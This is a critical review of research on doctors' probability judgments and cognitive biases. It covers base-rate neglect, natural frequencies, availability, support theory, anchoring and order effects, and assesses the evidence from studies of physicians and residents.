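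Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, found no such gap. They randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to a 15-minute video on either trees of counts or the formula. The tree and formula groups averaged 87 and 86 per cent straight after the video, and 72 and 68 per cent a month later, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among students with no earlier lessons on test accuracy, the tree group did better a month later, by 75 to 59 per cent, but the researchers had not originally planned to analyse these students separately. The questions were multiple-choice and the students had already scored 69 per cent before the training, which left less room for either method to show an advantage.

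The original format still matters after people learn to convert percentages into counts. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, tested 577 German medical students before and after an hour's training. Correct answers rose from 36 to 64 per cent on a problem in percentages and from 68 to 89 per cent on one in counts. Even after training, the students did no better on the percentage problem than they had done on the count problem before it. The gap between the problems may partly reflect their difficulty, since one was about poisonous mushrooms and the other about men in a choir.

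### The quarrel of 1996

Gigerenzer had meanwhile used the evidence on counts in a wider attack on the heuristics programme. In 1991 he wrote that "biases are not biases" and that heuristics "are meant to explain what does not exist". In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) reduced the dispute to two complaints, that the programme's norms were narrow and that its heuristics were vague.

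Gigerenzer complained that Tversky and Kahneman's norms were too narrow, because they counted answers as errors by a standard that not every statistician accepts. People who define probability as a long-run frequency think it applies to a large group of women with positive mammograms but not to one woman, who either has cancer or does not. For them, Eddy's question about a single patient has no correct answer. Gigerenzer also complained that representativeness and the other heuristics are so vague that they explain "everything and nothing". A critic can attach such a label to almost any mistake afterwards, but the label does not specify the steps a person takes to reach an answer, so it does not predict which mistake will occur.

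Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, objected that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and ignored critical evidence. Their main factual point was that people also make large, systematic errors when judging frequencies, so using counts does not eliminate biases. Gigerenzer replied that he had never simply claimed that it does. He had proposed models that predict when people judge frequencies well and when badly.

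In medicine, the complaint about norms is weaker than the complaint about vagueness. A doctor has to advise one patient and cannot decline on the grounds that probabilities apply only to groups. The physicians' estimates of 75 per cent would also be wrong for a group of women with positive mammograms. The complaint about vagueness is stronger for test results, where representativeness makes no single definite prediction, but it does not apply to the study of internists, which measured resemblance separately.

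Much of the disagreement about frequencies comes from treating two tasks as one. People can be poor at estimating frequencies from memory but good at reasoning with counts they are given. The surgeons who estimated the death rate for their whole service had to rely on memory, and many of them must have been very inaccurate, whereas Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's physicians had the counts on paper.

In the same year, Jonathan Koehler argued that researchers had overstated how much people neglect base rates. He held that people usually give base rates some weight, and that how much depends on the task. Johnson and Tubau cite his paper as a theoretical and methodological critique of base-rate neglect as a general explanation.

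### What the physicians' answers settle

The results from the 48 physicians support part of Koehler's case. When the information was given as percentages, 42 of their 96 answers came from formulas that leave out the prevalence, so the physicians often ignored it completely. When it was given as counts, the number fell to 11. The same people worked in both formats, so differences in training or ability cannot explain the change. Physicians do neglect prevalence, but if this came from a fixed way of thinking about disease, they should have neglected it to a similar extent in both formats.

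Their results also show that percentages cause a large share of the errors on problems of this kind, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage claimed. But the physicians still got more than half of the problems in counts wrong, so the format cannot be the only cause. The results also cannot show that minds evolved to use counts, because the counts shortened the calculation and made the subgroups easier to see.

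A correct answer from counts does not prove that a doctor understands prevalence, either. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer mention a 1986 questionnaire in which only 13 of 50 German physicians realised that a test's positive predictive value rises with prevalence. The other 37 might well have solved Eddy's problem in counts, because the counts already include the prevalence. They would be stuck when a patient differed from the group behind the counts. If a woman's lump has a 20 per cent chance of being malignant, the figure of 79 in 1,029 does not apply to her. The doctor would have to start again with 1,000 women, of whom 200 have cancer, and work out that 158 of those 200 and 77 of the other 800 test positive.

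The odds form works better with such changes, though few people find it easy. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared the two methods among 167 medical and 162 psychology students. After one positive test, 36 per cent found the right answer with counts and 22 per cent with odds. After a second positive test, 5 per cent did so with counts and 11 per cent with odds. With odds, the student multiplies 10 to 990 by 8 twice, whereas with counts the student has to turn the test's results back into percentages and apply them to the people who tested positive the first time.

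Both methods also assume that the doctor starts from figures, but 26 of the 48 physicians interviewed in Munich and Düsseldorf said they very seldom or never used statistical information to interpret a test.

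## Judging by what comes to mind: availability and recent cases

A doctor who does not use published figures may estimate from memory how common a disease is. Under the availability heuristic, the doctor judges a disease to be common if it comes to mind easily. This leads to error when cases are memorable because of something other than frequency, such as a patient seen yesterday, a dramatic death or a week of newspaper coverage. The doctor then starts with too high a pretest probability, and the posttest probability will also be too high even if the doctor applies Bayes' theorem correctly.

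Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect with lists of well-known men and women. On some lists the men were more famous, and on others the women were. People wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list.

Doctors' reactions to recent patients are harder to interpret, because a recent patient can be real evidence. If an outbreak raises the prevalence of an infection from 5 to 20 per cent, the probability of infection after a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 6 rises from 24 to 60 per cent. A doctor whose estimates stayed the same after a run of such cases would be making a mistake. To demonstrate a bias, researchers must show that recent cases changed a doctor's estimate more than they should have, or changed it when they carried no information.

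### Links between signs and diagnoses

Tversky and Kahneman also used availability to explain how people judge whether two things go together. The psychologists Chapman and Chapman had shown untrained people a diagnosis for each of several hypothetical mental patients, along with a drawing of a person by that patient. The participants later estimated how often each diagnosis had accompanied various features of the drawings. They greatly overestimated how often patients diagnosed as suspicious had drawn peculiar eyes. The Chapmans called this *illusory correlation*. It persisted even when the diagnosis and the feature were negatively correlated, and it kept people from noticing real relationships.

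The participants had independently arrived at many of the beliefs that clinicians held, without good evidence, about such drawings. The clinicians may therefore have got their beliefs from the same associations rather than from their patients. Tversky and Kahneman argued that suspicion brings eyes to mind more readily than any other part of the body, and that people mistake this strong association for a memory of often seeing the two together. Resemblance would explain the result about as well, since peculiar eyes can look suspicious.

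An illusory correlation, such as a false belief that a sign often accompanies a disease, would raise a doctor's estimate of the sign's likelihood ratio, whereas a memorable recent case raises the doctor's estimate of the pretest probability. If a sign occurs in 30 per cent of patients with a disease and 30 per cent of those without it, the ratio is 1 and the sign should not change the odds of disease. A doctor who thinks it occurs in 60 per cent of patients with the disease will double the odds whenever it appears.

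### Recent patients with bacteraemia

Poses and Anthony (1991), in *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia*, looked for the availability heuristic in doctors treating real patients. They studied 227 university hospital inpatients who had blood cultures for suspected bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). The house officers who ordered the cultures estimated the probability that each would be positive and reported their recent experience with bacteraemia.

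The house officers overestimated the probability of bacteraemia for most patients, as doctors often do with other diseases. They were only moderately good at distinguishing patients who had it from those who didn't. Given one of each, they would have assigned the higher probability to the patient with bacteraemia about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two measures of recalled experience were associated with higher estimates, even after Poses and Anthony adjusted for several clinical findings and the severity of the illness.

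They concluded that availability may lead doctors to mistake random variation for a real trend. Such variation can be large. If 10 per cent of cultures are positive, a doctor who orders 20 a month will get two positive results on average. By chance alone, about 13 per cent of these doctors would get four or more in a given month and 12 per cent would get none, but neither group would have learned much about the next patient.

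The study has the advantage of recording the doctors' probabilities, but the researchers did not control the doctors' recent experience. Some may have worked where bacteraemia was more common, which would make their memories useful evidence. The influence could also have run the other way, since a doctor who already suspects bacteraemia may remember earlier cases more easily.

Poses and Anthony also found that doctors gave lower estimates for patients who were more likely to die if they had bacteraemia. They called this wishful thinking, a motive that Tversky and Kahneman had deliberately set aside. Availability was therefore at most one of the influences on these estimates.

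### Residents who had just seen a similar disease

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) controlled which diseases 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in Rotterdam had seen recently. The residents first judged the diagnoses given for six written cases, then diagnosed eight new cases without analysing them at length. Four of the new cases looked like earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Finally, the residents reconsidered those four by systematically going back over the findings.

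| Average score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases unlike the earlier ones | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Cases like the earlier ones | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Cases like the earlier ones, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the similar cases, as availability predicts. They also gave the earlier diagnosis an average of 1.44 times when they had recently seen it, compared with 0.72 when they had not. But the first-year residents did better on the similar cases, by almost the same margin, and both differences were statistically significant. Averaged over the two years, the residents scored about 1.8 on both kinds of case. Anyone who cites the second-year result as evidence of availability has to explain the opposite result among the first-years.

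The Reuters Health headline *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) was overstated. Before reflection, second-year residents scored higher than first-years across all eight cases (3.74 versus 3.45 out of 8).

Reflection raised the second-year residents' score on the similar cases nearly to their score on the other four. This fits the idea that reflection counteracted the bias, but it also helped the first-years, who had shown no bias. The residents did not reconsider the other four cases, so reflection may improve diagnosis in general rather than counteract this bias. Steven Pauker and John Wong pointed out in an editorial that reflection also takes time, and they thought doctors would have to use it selectively.

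*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014) reports a later variation on this method with other residents. In it, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed cases that resembled one disease or the other. They were about twice as likely to mistake a case for a disease if they had read about that disease. After reflection, their accuracy on cases resembling the disease they had read about rose from 0.56 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as their accuracy on the other cases.

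An experimenter chose the encyclopaedia entry, so reading it gave the residents no evidence that the next patient had the disease and no good reason to diagnose it more often. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases is also unlikely to explain the result, because the cases that resembled one entry served as the comparison for residents who had read the other.

Two later experiments tested whether knowledge protects doctors from availability bias. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 91 Brazilian residents two hours' practice in distinguishing diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. A week later, the residents saw a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed some cases that resembled hepatitis and others that resembled inflammatory bowel disease.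 Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, measured how well 62 Dutch residents already knew the findings that separate similar diseases, without training them. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used the original method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States.

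| Experiment | Effect of the earlier disease on all residents | Residents in whom it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues (2010) | None | Second-years, but reversed in first-years |
| *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* | Accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.56 | The group as a whole |
| Mamede and colleagues (2020), Brazil | Accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.32, not significant | Those without the relevant practice, whose accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.24 |
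| Mamede and colleagues (2020), Netherlands | None | Possibly those with less knowledge (p = 0.06) |
| Staal and colleagues | None | None |

The overall result in Brazil understates the bias, because some residents had practised on the diseases that might have misled them. The bias was clear among those who had not. The Dutch results are weaker, and Staal and colleagues found no significant effect in the largest of the five experiments. They suggest that their cases had so many possible diagnoses that residents had to think analytically. If they are right, the bias depends on the choice of cases. A recently encountered disease can mislead residents, especially those who do not know how to tell it from similar diseases, but it does not do so reliably.

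Staal and colleagues asked residents how confident they were in their own diagnoses, but none of the experiments recorded every resident's estimate of how probable the earlier disease was in the new cases. A resident who names hepatitis may have come to think it more common, or may have stopped considering other diagnoses once it came to mind. Only the first explanation would fit availability as a way of judging probability. Resemblance also contributed to the errors, because the experimenters had chosen new cases that looked like the earlier disease.

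### Emergency doctors after a pulmonary embolism

Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined 416,720 visits by patients with shortness of breath from 2011 to 2018. The patients saw 7,370 doctors at 104 American hospitals for military veterans. On 9 per cent of visits, doctors tested for pulmonary embolism, a possible cause of the symptom, with a blood test, a CT scan or both. Ly compared how often each doctor tested for embolism before and after diagnosing a patient with one.

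In the ten days after a diagnosis, the testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a relative increase of 15 per cent. Ly found no statistically significant increase in any later ten-day period up to day 60.

The design deals with several other explanations:

- Each doctor served as his or her own comparison, so differences between cautious and relaxed doctors cannot explain the increase.
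- The patients' ages and recorded risk factors did not change noticeably after the diagnosis, so a run of riskier patients is unlikely to be the cause.
- Doctors did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, which suggests that they had not started testing more in general.
- A diagnosis of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was not followed by more testing for embolism, so a serious lung diagnosis of any kind was not enough.

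An outbreak is also an unlikely explanation, because pulmonary embolism is not contagious. But a doctor can still learn from a single case. A doctor who knew only that 1 of 100 earlier patients had an embolism would reasonably raise the estimate from 1 to about 2 per cent if the next patient had one. With 10 cases among 1,000 patients, one more would raise it only from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. The First10EM blog post *empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine* raises another form of this objection, that some doctors may have learned the risk factors for embolism only after making the diagnosis.

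Learning should last longer than ten days, so a brief increase in testing would favour availability as the explanation. Ly is rightly cautious about how brief the increase was, because the confidence interval for every later period included an effect as large as the first. Ly also found that testing was 0.87 points higher over the 60 days after a diagnosis than over the 60 days before. An increase of 1.4 points that lasted only ten days would average about 0.2 points over 60. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different starting periods, but the increase may well have lasted longer than ten days.

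More testing also does not prove that the doctors' estimates of probability rose. A doctor orders a test when the probability of disease seems high enough to justify it, and a recent embolism could instead have lowered that threshold by making a missed case seem more frightening. Fear of being sued is a less likely reason, because patients cannot bring malpractice suits in civil court against these doctors. Regret or worry could still have had this effect. (Testing for embolism was also the outcome when Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, studied triage notes.)

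Even if the doctors' estimates did rise, they may have become more accurate. Ly could not determine whether the doctors had begun to test too much or had previously tested too little. Comparing the share of tests that found an embolism before and after the diagnosis would not have helped, because Ly had defined the earlier period as one without such a diagnosis.

The same difficulty affects research on treatment. UMass Amherst describes a study of 86,000 deliveries by the health economist Manasvini Singh, who found that doctors were more likely to switch between vaginal and caesarean delivery if their previous patient had suffered complications. Those complications did not change the next patient's needs, so this is good evidence that a memorable case can influence treatment. But a doctor could switch to avoid repeating a bad experience without believing that complications had become more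 likely.

### Diagnoses that nobody mentions

Availability can also affect an estimate when a doctor fails to consider some of the alternatives. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Tversky and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 house officers at Stanford. Half, chosen at random, divided a total probability of 100 per cent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

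The three extra diagnoses were already included in "none of the above" on the short list, so naming them should have made no difference. Yet house officers with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one. If a test for gastroenteritis had a likelihood ratio of 6, a positive result would raise these estimates to 73 and 53 per cent.

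This experiment avoids the main problems of the studies of recent cases. The house officers gave probabilities, the patient was the same for everyone, and the longer list contained no new facts about her. But the house officers may not have forgotten any of the diagnoses. Appendicitis is a familiar cause of pain in that part of the abdomen, and most of them must have thought of it. Redelmeier and colleagues allowed for this, suggesting that a list can remind doctors of a possibility or make them give more weight to one they had already considered.

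They found a similar effect where there was little to forget. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The outcomes were death in hospital, death after discharge but within a year, survival for one to ten years, and survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates added up to far more than 100 per cent:

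14 + 26 + 55 + 69 = 164 per cent

The physicians who judged survival beyond ten years put its probability at 69 per cent on average, which left 31 per cent for all other outcomes. Their colleagues' estimates for those outcomes totalled 95 per cent. No physician was inconsistent, since each judged only one outcome. But because the physicians were assigned to outcomes at random, accurate estimates would have added up to about 100 per cent on average.

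Tversky and Koehler's *support theory* explains such totals by supposing that people give too little weight to possibilities not named in the question. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and give each a weight of 1. Someone asked about one of them should weigh it against a combined 3 for the rest, which gives 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If the three unnamed outcomes receive a combined weight of only 2, the answer becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33 per cent. If four people each judge a different outcome this way, their answers will total 133 per cent.

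When there are only two possible outcomes, the theory predicts that their estimated probabilities will add up to 100 per cent. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by asking 149 medical students in Toronto about the same man. Half estimated the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and the others estimated the probability that he would die there. Their average answers were 78 and 21 per cent, a total of 99.

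This result also helps answer the objection that doctors treat a question about an outcome as a hint that the outcome is plausible, because such a hint should have raised the estimates of both survival and death. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. The objection is harder to dismiss in another experiment, where students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent recommended a CT scan of her head. When it also mentioned four more alarming conditions, 32 per cent did. A student could reasonably have thought that the writer had a reason for naming them.

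Another possible explanation, besides forgetting or neglecting diagnoses, is that doctors start by giving each listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 33 per cent with three options and 17 per cent with six, close to the house officers' 31 and 16 per cent for gastroenteritis. If each physician in Tel Aviv likewise started from a 50 per cent chance for the named outcome, the four estimates would tend to add up to more than 100 per cent. Equal shares do not explain everything, since "none of the above" received 50 per cent on the short list instead of 33.

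Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors list the other possible diagnoses before judging the probability of one. This should help a doctor who has fixed on a single disease. But the house officers' answers do not prove that the longer list produced better estimates, because the correct probabilities for the woman with abdominal pain were unknown.

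## Starting points and first diagnoses: anchoring

If the Stanford house officers gave each listed diagnosis an equal share and then adjusted too little, they were anchoring in the original, numerical sense. Doctors more often use "anchoring" to mean sticking to a first diagnosis. Experimenters have shown that an irrelevant number can sway doctors' estimates. It is much less clear that doctors hold on to a diagnosis for the same reason, or that they are wrong to do so.

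### The wheel of fortune

In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants first judged whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the quantity by moving up or down from it. The median estimate of the percentage of African countries was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

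People can also supply their own anchor. In one experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

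Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain some errors about combined events. If each of seven steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. Someone who starts from 90 per cent and adjusts too little will overestimate it. This could also explain why obstetricians and lung specialists overestimated the probability of a two-step sequence. A doctor may start from the probability of the more likely step and stop adjusting before reaching that of the less likely one.

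### An irrelevant number and a possible embolism

In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) tried a similar method on 191 family physicians in Iowa. The physicians read about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain, a slight fever and shortness of breath. Some of her findings suggested a pulmonary embolism and others counted against it. One group judged whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than 1 per cent, and the other whether it was more or less than 90 per cent. Both groups then estimated the chance.

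The estimates averaged 23 per cent after the low number and 53 per cent after the high one. The odds were 3.8 times as high after the high number, about the change a moderately useful test result would produce. No group answered without an anchor, so the high number may have raised the estimates, the low number may have lowered them, or both.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Brewer and colleagues told some of the physicians that a patients' group would review their answers, and asked them to justify them in writing. These physicians' averages were 21 and 54 per cent, compared with 24 and 53 per cent among the rest.

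A more serious objection is that nobody told the physicians the numbers were arbitrary, so a doctor could have taken the 90 per cent as a hint that an embolism was likely. The wheel of fortune avoids this problem because participants saw that the number was random. In the randomised trial *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, random numbers also shifted people's ratings of a hypothetical patient's pain, but the effect on health care providers remained a question for later research.

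The anchors made no difference to what the Iowa physicians would do for the patient. This may be because treatment was measured crudely, with only three levels (wait; test; treat or hospitalise), and 112 of the 174 physicians in the analysis chose testing. Ordering a test for a possible embolism is sensible whether its probability is judged to be 23 or 53 per cent.

Brewer and colleagues think it more likely that two effects cancelled out. Someone who considers whether the chance could be 90 per cent looks for reasons why it might be, and still has those reasons in mind when estimating it. But 50 per cent also seems low after thinking about 90 per cent and high after thinking about 1 per cent. If this explanation is right, part of the 30-point gap reflects how the physicians used the percentage scale rather than how worried they were about the patient. The evidence for it is indirect, and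 Brewer and colleagues accept that the anchors may have had no effect on treatment.

### Which number a doctor starts from

Anchoring is hard to apply to a problem like Eddy's because a doctor could start from any of several numbers. A doctor who starts from the sensitivity of 79 per cent and adjusts too little might well answer 75 per cent, while one who starts from the prevalence of 1 per cent and adjusts too little will give an answer below the correct 7.7 per cent. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's physicians made errors in both directions, depending on the format. Anchoring can fit either error after the fact, but it does not predict which one doctors will make without a rule for which number they start from.

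The starting number also determines whether anchoring does harm. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that giving clinicians a base rate as an explicit starting point can counteract base-rate neglect. They cite only a magazine's website for this, but the arithmetic supports it. With Eddy's numbers, a doctor who starts from 1 per cent and barely adjusts will be much closer to the correct probability than one who starts from 79 per cent.

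### From a number to a diagnosis

Medical writers have often credited Tversky and Kahneman with the other meaning of "anchoring" too. A 2008 column in I.M. Matters, a magazine for internists, traced anchoring to them and other psychologists, but described it as a tendency to seize on what comes first. AHRQ, an American government agency for health care research, describes anchoring as sticking with an initial impression even as new information arrives, and distinguishes it from *premature closure*, which is failing to consider other diagnoses once an impression has formed.

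Unlike the number from a spin of the wheel, a first diagnosis is a category, so a doctor can adjust its probability up or down but not the diagnosis itself. A first diagnosis also usually rests on evidence about the patient, whereas the number on the wheel was unrelated to the question about Africa.

Martínez and Martínez argue that some supposed anchoring is really *confirmation bias*, in which a doctor looks for evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis, interprets unclear evidence in its favour and discounts evidence against it. They describe anchoring as giving too much weight to an initial piece of information, which can be meaningless, whereas confirmation bias requires a hypothesis and affects how a doctor gathers and judges later evidence.

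In a Spanish experiment, Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues found that a patient's suggestion of a serious disease influenced physicians' diagnoses (p = 0.016). The researchers interpreted this as anchoring, but because the suggestion named a disease, it could instead have led physicians to search selectively for supporting evidence. The researchers had not recorded what the physicians suspected before hearing the suggestion. The physicians may also have treated the suggestion as evidence, since patients sometimes know things about their own history that the written case leaves out.

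Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups to separate the two biases. Some physicians would receive a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a suggested diagnosis. For each type of cue, half the physicians would write down their own hypotheses before receiving it and half afterwards. The experimenters could also record which tests the physicians request. A physician who orders only tests that could support the suggested disease, and none that could establish an alternative, would be showing confirmation bias.

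The second part of the proposal is more promising than the first. The number 47 might shift a probability estimate, but it does not point to any disease, so if it didn't change diagnoses, that would be weak evidence about anchoring. Anchoring and confirmation bias may also be less distinct than the proposal assumes. According to Brewer and colleagues, an irrelevant number influences people by making them search their memories for reasons it might be right, which is itself a kind of confirmation bias.

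### The order of two findings

Early evidence should influence a doctor, and Bayes' theorem determines by how much. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. An examination finding has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a blood result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25.

| | Odds at the start | After the first finding | After the second finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination, then blood result | 1 to 4 (20%) | 6 to 4 (60%) | 1.5 to 4 (27%) |
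| Blood result, then examination | 1 to 4 (20%) | 0.25 to 4 (6%) | 1.5 to 4 (27%) |

Two doctors who receive the same two findings in opposite orders should disagree sharply after the first finding but agree after the second, because the likelihood ratios, 6 and 0.25, have the same product in either order. If the findings tend to occur together, the second one needs a likelihood ratio calculated among patients who already have the first, but the order still does not affect the final answer.

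A doctor who keeps a first diagnosis despite contrary evidence may therefore be right. If the blood result had a likelihood ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.25, the disease would still be more likely than not after both findings, with a probability of 51 per cent. Doctors can also lose confidence in a diagnosis too easily, as many of the surgeons did in the vignette about dead bone.

Changing the order of identical information thus cleanly tests whether first impressions count for too much. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, ran this test with 315 family physicians. All first learned that a young woman had pain on urinating, and put the chance of a urinary tract infection at about 68 per cent. Her history and physical examination supported that diagnosis, but her laboratory results did not. One group received the history and examination before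 the laboratory results, and the other received the laboratory results first.

| Average estimate | History and examination first | Laboratory results first |
|---|---|---|
| After the complaint | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| After all the information | 50.9% | 59.1% |

Physicians who saw the supporting evidence first ended with an estimate 8 points lower than those who saw it last, because physicians gave more weight to the history and examination when these came last. Clinging to a first impression would have had the opposite result. This is a *recency effect*, the opposite of a *primacy effect*, in which early information counts for too much. The effect was fairly small. The odds implied by the two final estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.8 for the irrelevant numbers in Iowa.

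Two earlier experiments on family physicians also found a recency effect. *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1995) found that physicians considered a patient's medical history much less important when they read it first than when they read it last. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (Chapman, Bergus and Elstein, 1996) found the effect in both more and less experienced physicians. Its vignette described a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. The possible diagnoses were a brain tumour and a transient ischaemic attack, which is a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain. Physicians thought an ischaemic attack less likely when the history of cancer came last than when it came first.

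According to an existing theory, people favour recent information when they revise their opinion at every step, and early information when they give one judgement at the end. The physicians favoured recent information under both conditions.

These results are surprising, since Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) count primacy among the most widely observed effects in behavioural research. Curley, Young and colleagues (1988), in *Primacy effects in clinical judgments of contingency*, did find it when medical students judged from a series of cases whether two things went together. Warning the students that they would have to recall the case frequencies reduced the effect, so without the warning they had probably paid less attention to the later cases. Doctors have much less time to lose attention when they read a vignette with three or four facts.

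The experiments on order do not rule out anchoring in the clinic. Every physician in the 1998 study heard the same complaint first, and all of them may have given it too much weight. The researchers also supplied all the findings. A doctor with a real patient chooses which questions to ask and which tests to run, so a first diagnosis can determine which evidence the doctor sees.

### Heart failure in the triage note

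Ly and colleagues looked for anchoring in the veterans' hospital records that Ly had used to study recent cases. They examined 108,019 visits to 104 emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. A triage nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient. The nurse mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits (4.1 per cent), and in the others might write only "shortness of breath".

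The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for the patients' age, other illnesses, history of heart failure and several risk factors for embolism.

| Adjusted result | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
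| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Doctors were about a third less likely to test for embolism when the note mentioned heart failure, yet about the same share of patients with and without that mention turned out to have an embolism within 30 days. Ly and colleagues concluded that the doctors may have anchored on heart failure, delaying the diagnosis of embolism.

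The delay affected few patients. After excluding people with an earlier diagnosis of acute embolism, Ly and colleagues counted 43 emboli within 30 days of the 4,219 visits where the note mentioned heart failure, and doctors had found two of them during the visit. For the other 97,699 visits, they counted 1,081 emboli, of which doctors had found 231 during the visit. The Yale physician F. Perry Wilson calculates that, if all these emboli were present from the start, doctors initially missed 95 per cent of them in the first group and 79 per cent in the second. At the second group's rate, doctors would have found about nine of the 43 during the visit instead of two.

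One objection is that the patients whose nurses' notes mentioned heart failure differed from the others. Seth Walsh-Blackmore, in a summary for emergency doctors, points out that 43.6 per cent of them had been in hospital for worsening heart failure in the previous year, compared with 25.5 per cent of the others. They were also less likely to have a fast heartbeat (13.7 versus 21.2 per cent), recent cancer (12.8 versus 16.0 per cent) or an earlier clot (11.1 versus 12.6 per cent). These differences make heart failure a better explanation for the breathlessness, or embolism a worse one, so a doctor could have had good reason to test such patients for embolism less often.

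Ly and colleagues reply that adjusting for these differences only shrank the gap in testing from 5.2 to 4.6 points. A smaller sample of closely matched visits gave similar results. They concede that the records lacked some relevant facts, such as whether both legs were swollen or whether the nurse knew that the patient's heart failure kept flaring up.

Their better argument is that the 30-day rates of embolism were similar even before adjustment. If an unrecorded sign had justified less testing, the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure should have had fewer emboli. The adjusted confidence interval includes a risk about a fifth lower, but that is still a smaller reduction than the one in testing. However, this argument holds only if the emboli were already there when the patients arrived. Some may have formed later, perhaps during a hospital stay for heart failure. If that happened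 more often to the patients with more severe heart failure, their risk at the time of the visit could have been lower.

Even if the doctors tested too little, the records don't show why. Wilson notes that they may have failed to think of embolism, or thought of it and judged it unlikely. Patients who blamed their heart failure when talking to the nurse may have told the doctor the same thing, so the note may have had no influence. The doctors ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for embolism. Martínez and Martínez associate this one-sided pattern with confirmation bias, but a doctor who simply judged heart failure more probable would have ordered the same tests.

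In an interview, *Cognitive Biases Can Influence Doctors' Decisions*, Ly introduced the study by describing the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The physicians Aberegg and Graham objected in a letter that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed and accepted that controlled experiments on anchoring to a diagnosis would be useful, but maintained that theirs was among the first studies to offer evidence of it in a clinical setting. Their claim is fair if anchoring means holding on to a diagnosis, but the study does not connect this behaviour to the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

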